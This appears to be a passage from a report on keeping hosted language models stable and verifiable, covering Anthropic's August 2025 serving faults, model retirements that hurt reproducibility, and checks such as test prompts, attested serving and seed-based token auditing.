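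The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system mistakenly sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% of the model's total, to servers being prepared for texts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its machines made the error much more common, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

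The second came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on its TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's software into instructions for TPUs. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. With certain batch sizes, this method returned wrong results and could leave out the most probable token. A fix that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem had hidden the fault until late August, when Anthropic removed the fix because it believed it had solved the underlying problem.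 The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably Opus 3. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. It gave no figures for how many requests the second and third faults affected.

Anthropic was slow to find the faults for several reasons. The first complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the company's standard tests did not show the decline users described. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different machines, and the same prompt could fail once and then work. Engineers also had trouble finding examples of the faults because Anthropic's privacy rules limited when they could read users' conversations.

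On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic told users that it had found the causes (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). It published the full account five days later. It also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers cannot confirm this.

Asking for a dated version of Claude would probably not have helped, because the weights were fine and the faults were in the servers. Anthropic said in its account it would continuously run quality tests on the systems that answer customers.

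Another decline in 2026 had a different cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to Claude Code in March and April made it worse for some users but did not affect the API or the weights, so monitoring only the API would not have revealed the problem.

### When a host retires a model

A host can also stop serving a model, which can be worse than a change for people who need to repeat a result. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that on 15 July 2026, a month after its measurements, the host withdrew four of the eight model versions in the study. Requests for the withdrawn models returned an error with a retirement date, which showed that this was not a temporary fault. Counting an earlier round of withdrawals, ten of the fifteen models that the study originally named were gone, so nobody can now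 run it as designed.

Hosts now retire models frequently. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. Google shut down its Gemini 2.0 Flash models on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4, to shut down on a single day in October. The study also cites trackers' estimates that a hosted model usually lasts 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24.

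*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found that nearly half of those published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) points out that even when a paper states the exact model, version, date and prompts, other researchers may be unable to repeat the work once the model is retired.

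Another host sometimes keeps a model available after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September. That gave researchers 143 more days with the model, though Amazon might run it differently.

### Dated versions and regular test prompts

Customers who need stable answers should ask for a dated version wherever the host offers one. This stops the host from moving them to a newer model when it updates an alias. Asking for a dated version costs nothing, but the protection lasts only until the host retires that version, and it does not cover server faults like Anthropic's.

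Regular test prompts can reveal some of those faults. A customer saves prompts from their own work along with the answers, resends the prompts every day or week, and checks whether the new answers differ from the saved ones by more than the usual variation. They have to save the first answers while the service is working well, because otherwise they have no good answers to compare with.

This kind of test can easily miss small faults. Suppose a customer had sent 100 test prompts a day to Sonnet 4 in early August 2025, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers. If the misrouted requests were spread evenly, there would have been about a 55% chance each day that at least one of the 100 went to the wrong server, and one poor answer would have looked like normal variation. If the customer had sent all 100 during the worst hour, on 31 August, about 16 would have gone to the wrong servers,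 which might have been enough to notice.

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the chosen token, which allows a much more sensitive test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used these probabilities to detect changes as small as one step of further training. But only 23% of the hosted versions the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned them.

Customers could also rely on public monitoring instead of building their own. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) presents a system that repeatedly tests hosted models and uses a website to publish the changes it detects. It found large differences in stability between hosts of the same model. Public monitoring might still miss a change that matters only for one customer's task.

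### Attested serving

With attested serving, the host's hardware provides evidence of what it is running. The model runs in a protected part of the machine called a trusted execution environment, which even the host's own staff cannot read or change. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the customer then checks the evidence in these steps:

1. The hardware computes a checksum of the software in the protected area and signs it.
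2. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the checksum with the one it expects.
3. The signed statement also includes the encryption key for the current connection and a new random number, so the host cannot reuse an old statement or one from a different machine.

This identifies the server software but not the model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how to add the weights. The server's code is public, so the customer can confirm that it computes a checksum of the weights it loads and includes that checksum in the signed evidence. For an open-weight model, the customer can compare the checksum with one computed from the developer's files. In the Maverick case, this would have shown whether the host was serving Meta's official release, as it claimed.

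Customers of a closed model have no file to compare, but they could still tell from a new checksum that the weights had changed. An outside auditor could also test the model and certify the results for that checksum. This would link safety tests to API responses. Abraham and Bucknall found no such link at any of the nine developers.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the loss of speed from running a model this way as modest. Attestation proves which software is running, but not that it is free of faults or malicious code. If Anthropic had used it in August 2025, customers could have seen that the software had changed but not that the change was harmful. Customers also have to trust the chip's maker. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that the method needs particular GPUs and does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic serves Claude on both, as well as on Nvidia GPUs.

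Mathematical proofs that a host did the right calculation would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they are far too slow for everyday use. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites one system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights.

### What a downloaded copy fixes

A downloaded copy of the weights does not change when the developer releases a new version, and no host can retire it. Researchers who used an open-weight model can rerun their experiment years later if they kept the files and can still find suitable hardware. With a closed model they can archive only the prompts and answers, which lets others check the analysis but not repeat the experiment.

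People who rent a model from a host can also check the host's answers against a trusted copy of the same model. Karvonen and colleagues do this using the seed, the starting number that determines a computer's "random" choices. If the host and the auditor use the same seed and sampling settings, they should choose almost the same tokens. The auditor gives the host's finished answer to the copy and checks, token by token, whether the copy would have chosen the same token. When it would not, the program measures how far apart the two choices were. In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of the tokens from correctly run models matched exactly, and about 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost every time. An auditor who cannot control the seed can set the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice.

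This check is stricter than a comparison of general style, but it can also react to harmless differences. With one of the three models, answers from Hugging Face's Transformers library differed from vLLM's about as much as answers from a server deliberately run at reduced precision did. The auditor has to decide how much difference is acceptable. A host that adds a system prompt would again look different.

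A model's answers depend on more than its weights, as the tests of Kimi K2 showed, so self-hosters also need to keep the container image and a record of the hardware and settings. An experiment run on a host's copy of an open-weight model is harder to repeat because the host may never have disclosed those details.

Self-hosters also have to find their own faults. Anthropic took weeks to find its own, even with thousands of users complaining and a team of engineers investigating. A small organization with one server may have only a few users to notice that the answers have become worse, and the server can return exactly the same wrong answer for months.
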